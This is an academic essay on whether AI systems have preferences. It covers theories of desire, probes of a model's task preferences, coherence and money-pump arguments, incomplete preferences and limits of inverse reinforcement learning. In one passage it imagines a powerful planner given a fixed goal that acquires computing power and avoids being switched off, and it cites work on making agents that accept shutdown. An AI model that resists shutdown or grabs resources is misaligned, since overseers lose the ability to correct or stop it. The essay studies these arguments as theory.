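The host meets the criteria of most theories of desire. Robert Stalnaker defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and the host had such a disposition. An interpreter of the kind Dennett describes would struggle to make sense of all those conversations without mentioning the party. Jerry Fodor required internal states that have meanings, cause behaviour and roughly fit the generalizations of everyday psychology. The sentence in the host's memory has a meaning and affects what the host does. The program's designers also set it up to work as a goal does in everyday psychology, so it meets Lewis's criterion too. The main exceptions are psychofunctionalism and, if the host feels nothing, the hedonic theory.

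This is a strong argument that the host wants something, but a weaker one that it has preferences. A stored goal of throwing a party doesn't determine whether the host would cancel the party to look after a sick neighbour. If the host had to choose, the language model would decide, and the files might not rank the two options. The host's preferences would then depend on whether the model tends to resolve such conflicts in a stable way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves say it isn't clear that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

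### What is inside the model

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world. Some of their evidence comes from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But representing the board is not the same as wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires.

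They find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of desires, since these agents break a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. They also give two reasons for doubt, which are that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Neither is a strong objection if preferences are defined by what they do, since an employee may get her goals from her manager and a person with severe amnesia can still prefer tea.

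A more serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the model has a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Both replies could fit the same conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein expect theories about inner representations to be easier to test on language models than theories about behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

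In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a model's choices between pairs of tasks to give each task a utility. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict these utilities. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the measured utilities. When a prompt included a line such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the model chose those tasks more often.

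They then changed the activity directly, adding the pattern that the probe had found to the activity on the words of one task and subtracting it from the activity on the words of the other, or the reverse. This moved the probability that Gemma would choose a given task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. So Gemma contains something that tracks how it ranks tasks and helps to cause its choices, which is much of the job that functionalists describe. The experiment doesn't show that this state combines with a wide range of beliefs, as the strict description requires.

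### Are they only characters?

A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it answer as someone quite different. So the preferences it shows may belong only to a character, which is no more an agent than Hamlet is. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues along these lines that the companion people seem to meet in a conversation is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, with only a written record of the conversation connecting them.

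Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch about where the character exists. They think it exists in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines contribute. They argue that the character's mind is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because attributing beliefs and desires to the character helps us predict the conversation.

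To show that this doesn't make every character real, Keeling and Street describe two people, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a talkative bard. Attributing desires to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game. But we can predict it better and more simply by attributing desires only to Roberta and Callum, so there are only two minds at the table. Keeling and Street argue that there is no such simpler explanation for a chatbot's character.

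Their reply assumes the interpretive view, which they don't try to prove. Someone who thinks preferences are inner states can instead use their point that two copies of a model are functional duplicates. If each copy reconstructs the same state from the conversation so far, the state does the same job in Texas as in Vancouver.

Gilg and colleagues' probe rated harmful tasks below harmless ones by default, but rated them higher when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The pattern they found in the assistant also steered the choices of every other character they tested. The characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanism behind their preferences, even though they prefer different things. The overlap is partial, since the assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of just 0.24. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single agent with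 its own preferences behind all the characters.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude mere characters in a different way. On their view, a marionette has no desires, however complicated its movements, because the explanation of each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They exclude the characters in a novel and the Microsoft Corporation for the same reason. The same reasoning would presumably also exclude Guala's committee, since its members think about how it should vote.

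This condition may also rule out the party host in Smallville. If the language model has beliefs about what the host would do next, the host looks like a marionette and the model like its puppeteer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a puppeteer is not part of the marionette, whereas the model is part of the agent and does its thinking. That seems right, although the desire for a party would then belong to the model and the files together, not to the character the files describe. But a committee's members are also part of the committee, so anyone who gives this answer has to accept that Guala's committee has preferences too.

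## Whether fitting a utility function shows anything about a system

A utility function fits both of the blue-shooting robots, although only Wei Dai's contains one. We can construct a utility function for anything that acts by giving a utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else it could have done.

Take a robot with one arm, which starts off pointing down. At each of three steps the robot either twitches, which flips the arm from down to up or from up to down, or rests, which leaves the arm where it is. Its program makes it twitch, rest, then twitch again. Here are the eight things it could have done:

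| Moves | Utility | Arm after each move |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch, twitch, twitch | 0 | Up, down, up |
| Twitch, twitch, rest | 0 | Up, down, down |
| Twitch, rest, twitch | 1 | Up, up, down |
| Twitch, rest, rest | 0 | Up, up, up |
| Rest, twitch, twitch | 0 | Down, up, down |
| Rest, twitch, rest | 0 | Down, up, up |
| Rest, rest, twitch | 0 | Down, down, up |
| Rest, rest, rest | 0 | Down, down, down |

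The robot's moves have the highest utility in the table, so it maximizes this function. If it had rested three times, we would have put the 1 in the last row. We would have found a function whatever the robot did, so we learn nothing about the robot by finding one. We can't use this method to predict its moves either. Once it has twitched and rested, functions with the 1 in the third or fourth row both fit so far, but they predict different last moves. A robot that moves at random is no harder to fit, because we can give all eight rows the same number.

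We have to choose the numbers carefully if we score each move separately and the moves affect how long the robot runs. Suppose another robot's program tells it to twitch at the first step and rest afterwards, but the first twitch breaks it. If we give it a point for each move that follows the program, obeying earns 1 point. Resting at the first step earns nothing, but the robot can then rest twice more and earn 2 points. To make following the program score highest again, we stop giving points once the robot departs from it.

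### From wrappers to warnings about AI

In 2010, a participant in a LessWrong debate about applying utility functions to humans described a version of this construction that converts any model of a person into a utility maximizer. The converted model runs the original, assigns a utility of 1 to the action the original outputs and 0 to all others, and then outputs the action with the highest utility. It behaves exactly like the original and is only slightly more complicated.

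An opponent asked what anyone would gain by this. The reply was that a common format lets us compare different agents, such as a human and a machine. But two functions made by this recipe differ only where the agents' actions differ, so comparing the functions is just comparing the actions again. In another exchange on the forum, about thermostats, a sceptic offered a utility-based model of the universe that assigns utility 1 to the actual universe and 0 to every other possible one.

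In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made more serious use of the construction to oppose an argument that *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out in steps. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards. Advanced AI will avoid such choices, so it will more or less maximize expected utility. Maximizing expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal, and highly capable systems that pursue goals different from ours are dangerous.

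Shah objected that a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. The twitching robot maximizes expected utility, but it doesn't gather resources or look for another way to twitch if something blocks its arm.

Shah made a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If someone assigning 1s and 0s to whole histories mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense only for functions that are wrong about something general, such as what people value. He did expect a system to pursue goals if it contained an explicit utility function, since such a function would have to be fairly simple.

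### Utility for states of the world

One reply is that the construction assigns utility to whole histories, when it should assign it only to states of the world. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this restriction in 2019.

Suppose utility depends only on the arm's position, and we add up the utility of its position after each move. Then no utility function makes the twitching robot's history the single best of the eight. If up is worth more than down, the best history is to twitch once and then rest twice, which keeps the arm up. If down is worth more, the best history is to rest three times. If the two are worth the same, all eight histories are equally good, including the robot's.

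But the restriction also rules out reasonable preferences. Ngo gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Grace mentions people who pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home, and the airline hasn't exploited them.

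If we describe states fully, the restriction no longer rules out anything, because no real system ever returns to exactly the same state. Even a traveller who gets back to where she started is older and remembers the trip. The robot's battery has a little less charge after each move, so the function fits again if we give a high utility to both "arm up with 98 per cent charge" and "arm down with 97 per cent charge".

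So someone has to decide which differences between states matter. One reply to Ngo proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world, such as a person or natural selection, is likely to distinguish them. Nobody cares what order the robot twitches and rests in, so under this rule no utility function could reward one order over the other. The rule is sensible, but it relies on facts about what makes systems the way they are, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't contain.

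### Twelve characters against eighty-three

Another reply is to allow utility functions over histories but check whether they make the system easier to describe. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximizing expected utility.

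We can carry out the comparison for the three-step robot, writing T for twitch and R for rest. In the programming language Python, this program predicts what it does:

`print("TRT")`

This one considers all eight histories and picks the one with the highest utility:

`print(max(["TTT","TTR","TRT","TRR","RTT","RTR","RRT","RRR"],key=lambda h:h=="TRT"))`

Both programs print TRT, but the first is 12 characters long and the second is 83. A better programmer could shorten the second, but it would still have to specify the robot's whole behaviour, because the utility function contains nothing else. By Fernandez's standard the robot is not goal-directed.

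For a robot that finds its way to a charger, a goal is a shorter description than a list of moves. On a grid of 100 squares, the robot and the charger can be on different squares in 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways. A list of first moves needs an entry for each of these, and each arrangement of walls needs its own list. "Take the shortest route to the charger", plus a program for finding routes, covers every position and every arrangement of walls.

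This is close to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device hypotheses. It has the same difficulty with the thermostat, whose rule and goal are about equally short. The count also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for finding the best history, the 83 characters would shrink a lot. Switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for a system with a long and varied record but can outweigh the evidence in a record of three twitches.

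Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system *seems* goal-directed to you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. Shah replied that the best model many of his relatives have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to using the looser version in arguments about AI risk. It doesn't apply to the stricter version, because the relatives' best model of the laptop isn't the shortest program that predicts it.

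Fernandez also shows that we can learn little about a system from its utility function alone, because a function that fits a harmless robot could also belong to a dangerous one. Suppose someone writes out the twitching robot's favourite history as an exact description of the world and gives it to a powerful planner as its only goal. The planner would have reason to acquire more computing power, to work out which actions lead to that history, and to avoid being switched off.

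### Pressure toward coherence

Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent, in the sense of fitting a single ranking. But she thinks that what matters is which behaviour is likely, and that coherence depends on a system's actual preferences and beliefs as well as on what it does.

She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, so they don't go anywhere. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

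A similar conflict could exist inside a single system. Grace describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. We could excuse this by saying that it wanted exactly these purchases. But if it really wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers may also want to fix it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

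Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. If a creature will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and it is very unlikely to come to want one particular sequence of trades. With a settled rate it will also waste less, much as a car gets further when two people with different destinations stop taking turns driving.

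Her argument refutes the inference from Shah's construction that coherence makes no difference to behaviour. But it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, and she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, humans still choose as Allais described. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Each of the program's purchases was an improvement by the standards it applied at the time, so it isn't obvious why its objection to the total cost should outweigh those judgments.

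Shah replied that he had not meant to deny any of Grace's points. He agreed that coherence arguments can explain how weak goals become strong ones if a system already cares about something reasonably simple. His claim was that intelligence alone does not guarantee even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarizes this position, stating that the arguments suggest some pressure toward coherence, but not that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed. Shah said the summary looked good to him.

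### Health points

Ngo was less satisfied with Grace's argument. It depends on internal preferences, but she suggests defining these by their tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is again a behavioural definition, and Ngo thinks it faces the same problem as before. His objection to the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximizers is that nobody knows what it means for a real agent, not that it is false.

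He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they contain health points.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, turned the comparison around by imagining a theorem which showed that the best way for doctors to decide whom to treat first was to give each patient a number of health points. That would be a great advance, he argued, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a system might help doctors set priorities, but not that it would help them design an artificial liver. For that they need to know about cells and tissues, and "the liver with the most health points" is not a useful specification.

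Kokotajlo's reply shows that a utility function can be useful without corresponding to anything inside a system, as economists have long assumed. But Ngo's doubt matters more to the question of what preferences are. One way to answer that doubt would be to find the relevant state in a particular system, as Gilg and colleagues partly did with their probe of Gemma. They also started from behaviour, but could then test whether something inside the model corresponded to the utilities.

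### The argument about outcomes

In a more recent comment on Shah's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose writings made coherence arguments popular, said that the any-behaviour construction doesn't address how his argument works. He argued that reinforcement learning based on later outcomes will penalize strategies that spend resources to end up where they started, as the drinker in the money pump did, and that natural selection does the same. He thinks this is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked what they want, and that it doesn't matter that going in circles would satisfy some strange preference over histories.

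His critics reply that the argument has two parts. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, and the second is that systems that care about outcomes will act coherently if they are capable enough. Only the second is a coherence argument. The first depends on how people train AI, which one critic thinks gives good reason to expect AI systems to have goals but doesn't make it inevitable.

The same critic imagines a classroom with a play stock market, where the students don't care about making play money and only want the prices to be numbers they find funny. Anyone who did want the money would find easy profits everywhere. One reply was that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to coherent traders. The reply is right about markets, which reward traders for having money, but it doesn't show that every AI system will be in a similar position.

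The remaining disagreement is partly about which arguments deserve the name "coherence arguments". Shah still endorses his original point. He also thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, though he doesn't think a theorem is the reason. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites both kinds of reason to expect utility maximizers: the loss from trading in circles, and the explicit numerical objective that reinforcement learning gives agents. It also describes a rival view, in which agents are active predictors.

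### Paying to go around in circles

Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales divides the case for predicting advanced AI with expected utility theory into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. Shah's construction undermines the last claim unless we know what kind of function the system has. The claim about avoiding exploitation rests on arguments like the money pump.

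Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If she will pay $20 for each taxi, she can go from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco, and lose $60, like the drinker who kept paying to swap her drink. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because she would have been in the same city with more money if she had stayed in San Francisco.

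She can avoid this by planning ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers, and that refusing one ends them. If she took the second ride, to San Jose, she would also take the third, and end up in San Francisco with $60 less. She would rather stay in Berkeley with $20 less, so she will refuse the second ride. The first ride will therefore leave her in Berkeley for $20, and she is happy to take it. She avoids being exploited even though her preferences still go in a circle.

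In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps meant to work even against agents who know every offer in advance. These don't show how often real agents face such offers. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that people would fail to learn to avoid it where it does.

### The egg and the wedding album

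Many writers on AI have said that theorems show agents must maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and neither are similar ones by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be made to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

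Thornley concentrates on completeness because an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume it. (Continuity has no real money pump anyway. The closest argument shows only that an agent who violates it might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is not a guaranteed loss.)

An agent that doesn't reliably choose one of two things over the other may be indifferent between them, or it may have no ranking of them. To tell which, we can improve one of the options slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But if someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help her decide. Thornley calls this lack of a ranking a preferential gap.

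The money pump for completeness exploits such gaps. She starts with the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. She has no preference against this, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album. She may accept that too, since a dollar doesn't close the gap, and she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Here are her possible results:

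| Her choices | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | The egg |
| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | The album |
| Accept both swaps | The egg minus a dollar |

Accepting both swaps is her only dominated option, and her preferences never require it. Thornley proposes that she never choose something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album, so under this rule she refuses the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

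Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options. Suppose an agent turned down A, which it prefers to B, and the rule then forced it to choose C over B, although it prefers B to C. By transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Everything it could get by refusing A would have been worse than A, so an agent that plans ahead would have chosen A.

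One objection is that the rule makes her act as if her preferences were complete, because once she has given up the egg, she treats the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. But if she had started with the album, she could have swapped it for the egg minus a dollar and kept that. Her choices depend on her history, so no single ranking of the objects explains them.

A better objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences can miss out on gains. Suppose an agent wants time on the mountain and time in the sea, and prefers one plan to another only if it gives more of one and no less of the other. A coin toss will decide which of two trips it is offered. Heads brings three extra hours on the mountain and one fewer in the sea, and tails brings the reverse. If the agent always stays at home when it has no preference, it gains nothing. If it accepts either trip, it gains an average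 of (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 hour of each, which it prefers. So it has a reason to decide in advance how it will trade one against the other, and once it has done this for many cases, its choices will look a lot like those of an agent with complete preferences.

Thornley can answer that the agent's preferences always permitted it to accept both trips, so it can get the gain without first completing its ranking. This shows that incomplete preferences don't *force* agents into dominated strategies. But the objection does show that agents face the kind of pressure Grace described to complete their preferences, at least for trade-offs they can foresee.

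Some researchers want to build such gaps into AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers how to make an AI agent that is useful but lets people shut it down. It proposes a lexicographic utility, a list of utility functions in which each is used only to break ties left by those before it. An agent with this utility violates continuity, because no gain on a later function can make up for even a tiny expected loss on an earlier one.

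Thornley's claim that no utility function represents incomplete preferences is compatible with the construction that fits one to any behaviour. We could give a 1 to the history in which the woman ends up with the album and a 0 to the rest. This function would represent what she did but not her preferences, because it ranks the album above the egg and she doesn't.

### A bank machine with a work ethic

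Even when someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, a theorem that lets us represent her as maximizing expected utility doesn't show that she has the beliefs and desires in the representation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a bank machine isn't a human teller, even though we can represent it as one who never tires of work.

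They illustrate this with a hypothetical Sherlock Holmes who maximizes expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, meaning his dispositions to choose. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain act would do so, but he is still disposed to keep her safe. The theorem takes only his preferences as input, so it gives him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

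Someone who holds the interpretive view might say that this Holmes is impossible, since his desires just are whatever best explains his choices. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an additional claim about the mind that doesn't follow from the theorem. They then pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to define degrees of belief and utilities by such a theorem, which is that the extra claim must be either empirical or not.

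If the claim is empirical, the evidence is against it. People break the axioms and give in to temptations they know are bad for them. Beliefs and desires also affect much more than choices, and other states interfere with their effects. For example, many people would sooner leave a room than brush a cockroach off a desk, even though they know it is harmless. If the claim is not empirical, Meacham and Weisberg think the resulting definition is uninteresting. Defining "utilities" as the theorem's numbers would teach us nothing about the desires we had hoped to measure.

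Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct match what a person believes. The dilemma is a strong argument against inferring beliefs and desires from a utility function, but it leaves open whether the bank machine has preferences. Meacham and Weisberg use "preferences" for dispositions to choose, which a bank machine may have. If preferences are inner states, those dispositions would not be enough either, and we would have to find out how the machine produces them.

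## Whether behaviour can separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes

A woman orders coffee at ten in the evening and lies awake until three. Perhaps she wanted the coffee more than sleep. Perhaps she wanted to sleep and believed the coffee was decaffeinated, or knew it wasn't and didn't think ahead. Her order depends on what she wants, what she believes and how well she reasons, so we have to infer three things from one piece of behaviour. The example of the two diners at Bella Napoli showed that different beliefs can hide different preferences. Mistakes make the inference harder still, because any preference fits the order if she is bad enough at acting on it.

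### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner. A reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. A planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. It covers everything between wanting something and doing it, including false beliefs, biases and lapses of attention. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person if the planner turns that reward into exactly what the person does.

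Here are four pairs that are compatible with the woman's order, if tea was the alternative:

| Planner | Reward | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Coffee |
| Orders coffee whatever the reward is | Coffee 0, tea 0 | Coffee |
| Counts only the next hour | Coffee 0.5 for the taste and −1 for the lost sleep, tea 0 | Coffee |

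Many people would choose the last description. The second and third look absurd, but nothing in her behaviour counts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the same behaviour. Further observation can't help, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and still can't rule out any reward.

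This does no harm if we only want predictions, since all four pairs predict coffee. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares this to having two equally useful scientific theories that always predict the same things. But a host who wants to do the woman a favour should bring her coffee if the first row is right and tea if the last one is. If he knows only that each drink's total reward lies between −1 and 1, his worst possible mistake leaves her 2 worse off. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss in that case to 1. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, implies that no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

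### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, and a planner that always does the worst thing sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take the simplest pair that fits someone's behaviour. A short addition turns its program into one that outputs the behaviour itself, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward. Another short addition then turns the behaviour into any of three odd pairs:

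- a planner that ignores its input and returns the behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, like the function we fitted to the twitching robot
- a planner that takes the lowest reward, with the same numbers made negative

So each odd pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The argument depends on these additions being short in the chosen programming language, as they are in ordinary ones.

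We can also take the reward and planner we think are correct, change the sign of the reward, and have the planner change it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. Simplicity therefore hardly helps us distinguish a woman who wants to sleep from one who wants to lie awake but mistakenly does what helps her sleep.

How much a few characters matter depends on how we weigh simplicity. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as in Orseau and colleagues' method, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the intended pair happened to be the shortest, it would then get more weight than any of the odd ones. The case against simplicity therefore depends on a further claim, that the intended pair is much longer than the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture.

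The account we want of a person's preferences and mistakes arguably contains information that their behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can describe the behaviour by recording the prices, but to describe the preferences we also have to say how much of each price was a mistake, and people disagree about that kind of judgement. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky questioned people about choices like those Allais devised, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

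This is persuasive about people, who have many biases of uneven strength, but less so about a chess program that looks three moves ahead. "It wants checkmate and sees three moves ahead" could be the shortest description of everything the program does, including its blunders. Choosing the simplest explanation would then lead to the intended pair.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help with people. Penalizing slow programs barely affects the planner that ignores its input, because that planner takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the first odd pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

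### When the agent makes no mistakes

If we assume that an agent reasons perfectly, we know its planner, but its reward is still ambiguous. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different rewards make a given way of acting optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every way of acting is then equally good. They suggest choosing a reward that makes the alternatives look as bad as possible and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one that is zero in all but a few states. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the behaviour itself is no evidence for them.

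Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, but different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A dollar that he gets only if she lives is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and one that he gets only if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally either way and gives her a two in three chance of living. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so they don't reveal that he actually thinks her chances are even.

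Watching an agent in different surroundings can reduce Ng and Russell's ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. In the standard model, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust point out that this model can fit anyone's behaviour if we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they take it. If a mouse turns left, toward some cheese, 80 per cent of the time, the rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right. These rewards fit the mouse's behaviour perfectly, but they assign all the value to the turn and none to the cheese. If we moved the cheese to the right, the model would predict that the mouse would keep turning left just as often.

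*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasizes that no amount of data from a single environment can separate such rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to fix the rewards up to a constant, as long as the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The proof requires us to know what the agent expects to follow from each action. If we don't know this, and there are ten situations with two actions in each, behaviour gives us only ten numbers, which are how often the agent takes the first action in each situation. From these we would need to infer 20 rewards, 200 probabilities for what the agent thinks will come next, and how much it discounts the future.

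We also need varied observations to infer preferences from social behaviour. An agent may help another because it cares about the other or because it gains something itself. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even if we know how altruistic agents are, we can't work out their own rewards unless we observe them in several groups. Under the same conditions, not knowing how altruistic they are adds no further ambiguity.

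Even when we know an agent's goal, its behaviour may not reveal its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that aims for the best average result for patients. It knows the exact success rates of its two treatments in training, which are 40 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. On one causal model that fits all the training data, A would succeed for 20 per cent of these patients and B for 80 per cent. On another, A would succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. A system with either model would choose B in training, but it would give the new patients B if it had the first model and A if it had the second. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when training behaviour is enough to rule out some choice in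 a new environment, and this example doesn't meet it.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some "normative assumptions" that we didn't get from observation. One candidate is that mistakes are random noise around the best choice, but many human mistakes are systematic. If the woman orders coffee every night and regrets it every morning, assuming that mistakes are random implies that she prefers coffee to sleep.

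A better approach is to describe the particular mistake. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents who discount the future in ways that can make them abandon their own plans, as when someone decides to skip the evening coffee and then orders it. Such a model still leaves a set of rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this ambiguity needn't matter if we only want to know what would be best for the agent, because we can use any reward that recommends the same actions as the true one.

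We can also study mistakes on tasks where we already know the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses people's performance on such tasks to estimate how noisy their choices are or what they wrongly believe about the task. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis servers. If we assume that servers care only about winning the game, and make some assumptions about the form of their beliefs, we can infer what they believe about their chances from where they choose to serve. The method works less well when we don't know the goal, since we may learn little about someone's errors in choosing a career from her errors at tennis.

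Researchers can also interfere with what the agent experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who chooses among slot machines and learns from the results. Suppose one machine pays out 40 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the player mistakes half of her losses for wins. The machines will seem to pay out 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of the time. She will play exactly like an unbiased player whose machines really pay out that often, so someone who sees only which machines she plays has to guess whether she is biased.

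Biechy and colleagues then let the observer force a machine to lose many times in a row. An unbiased player will give up on it, but a player with confirmation bias, who discounts losses on a machine she already trusts, will keep playing. Under their assumptions, a finite run of losses is enough to tell the two apart. The test fails for a player whose only bias is to overlook some of her wins, because she learns from losses just as an unbiased player does. Both results assume that we know how the player learns apart from the bias, so we can identify one kind of mistake only by making assumptions about the rest.

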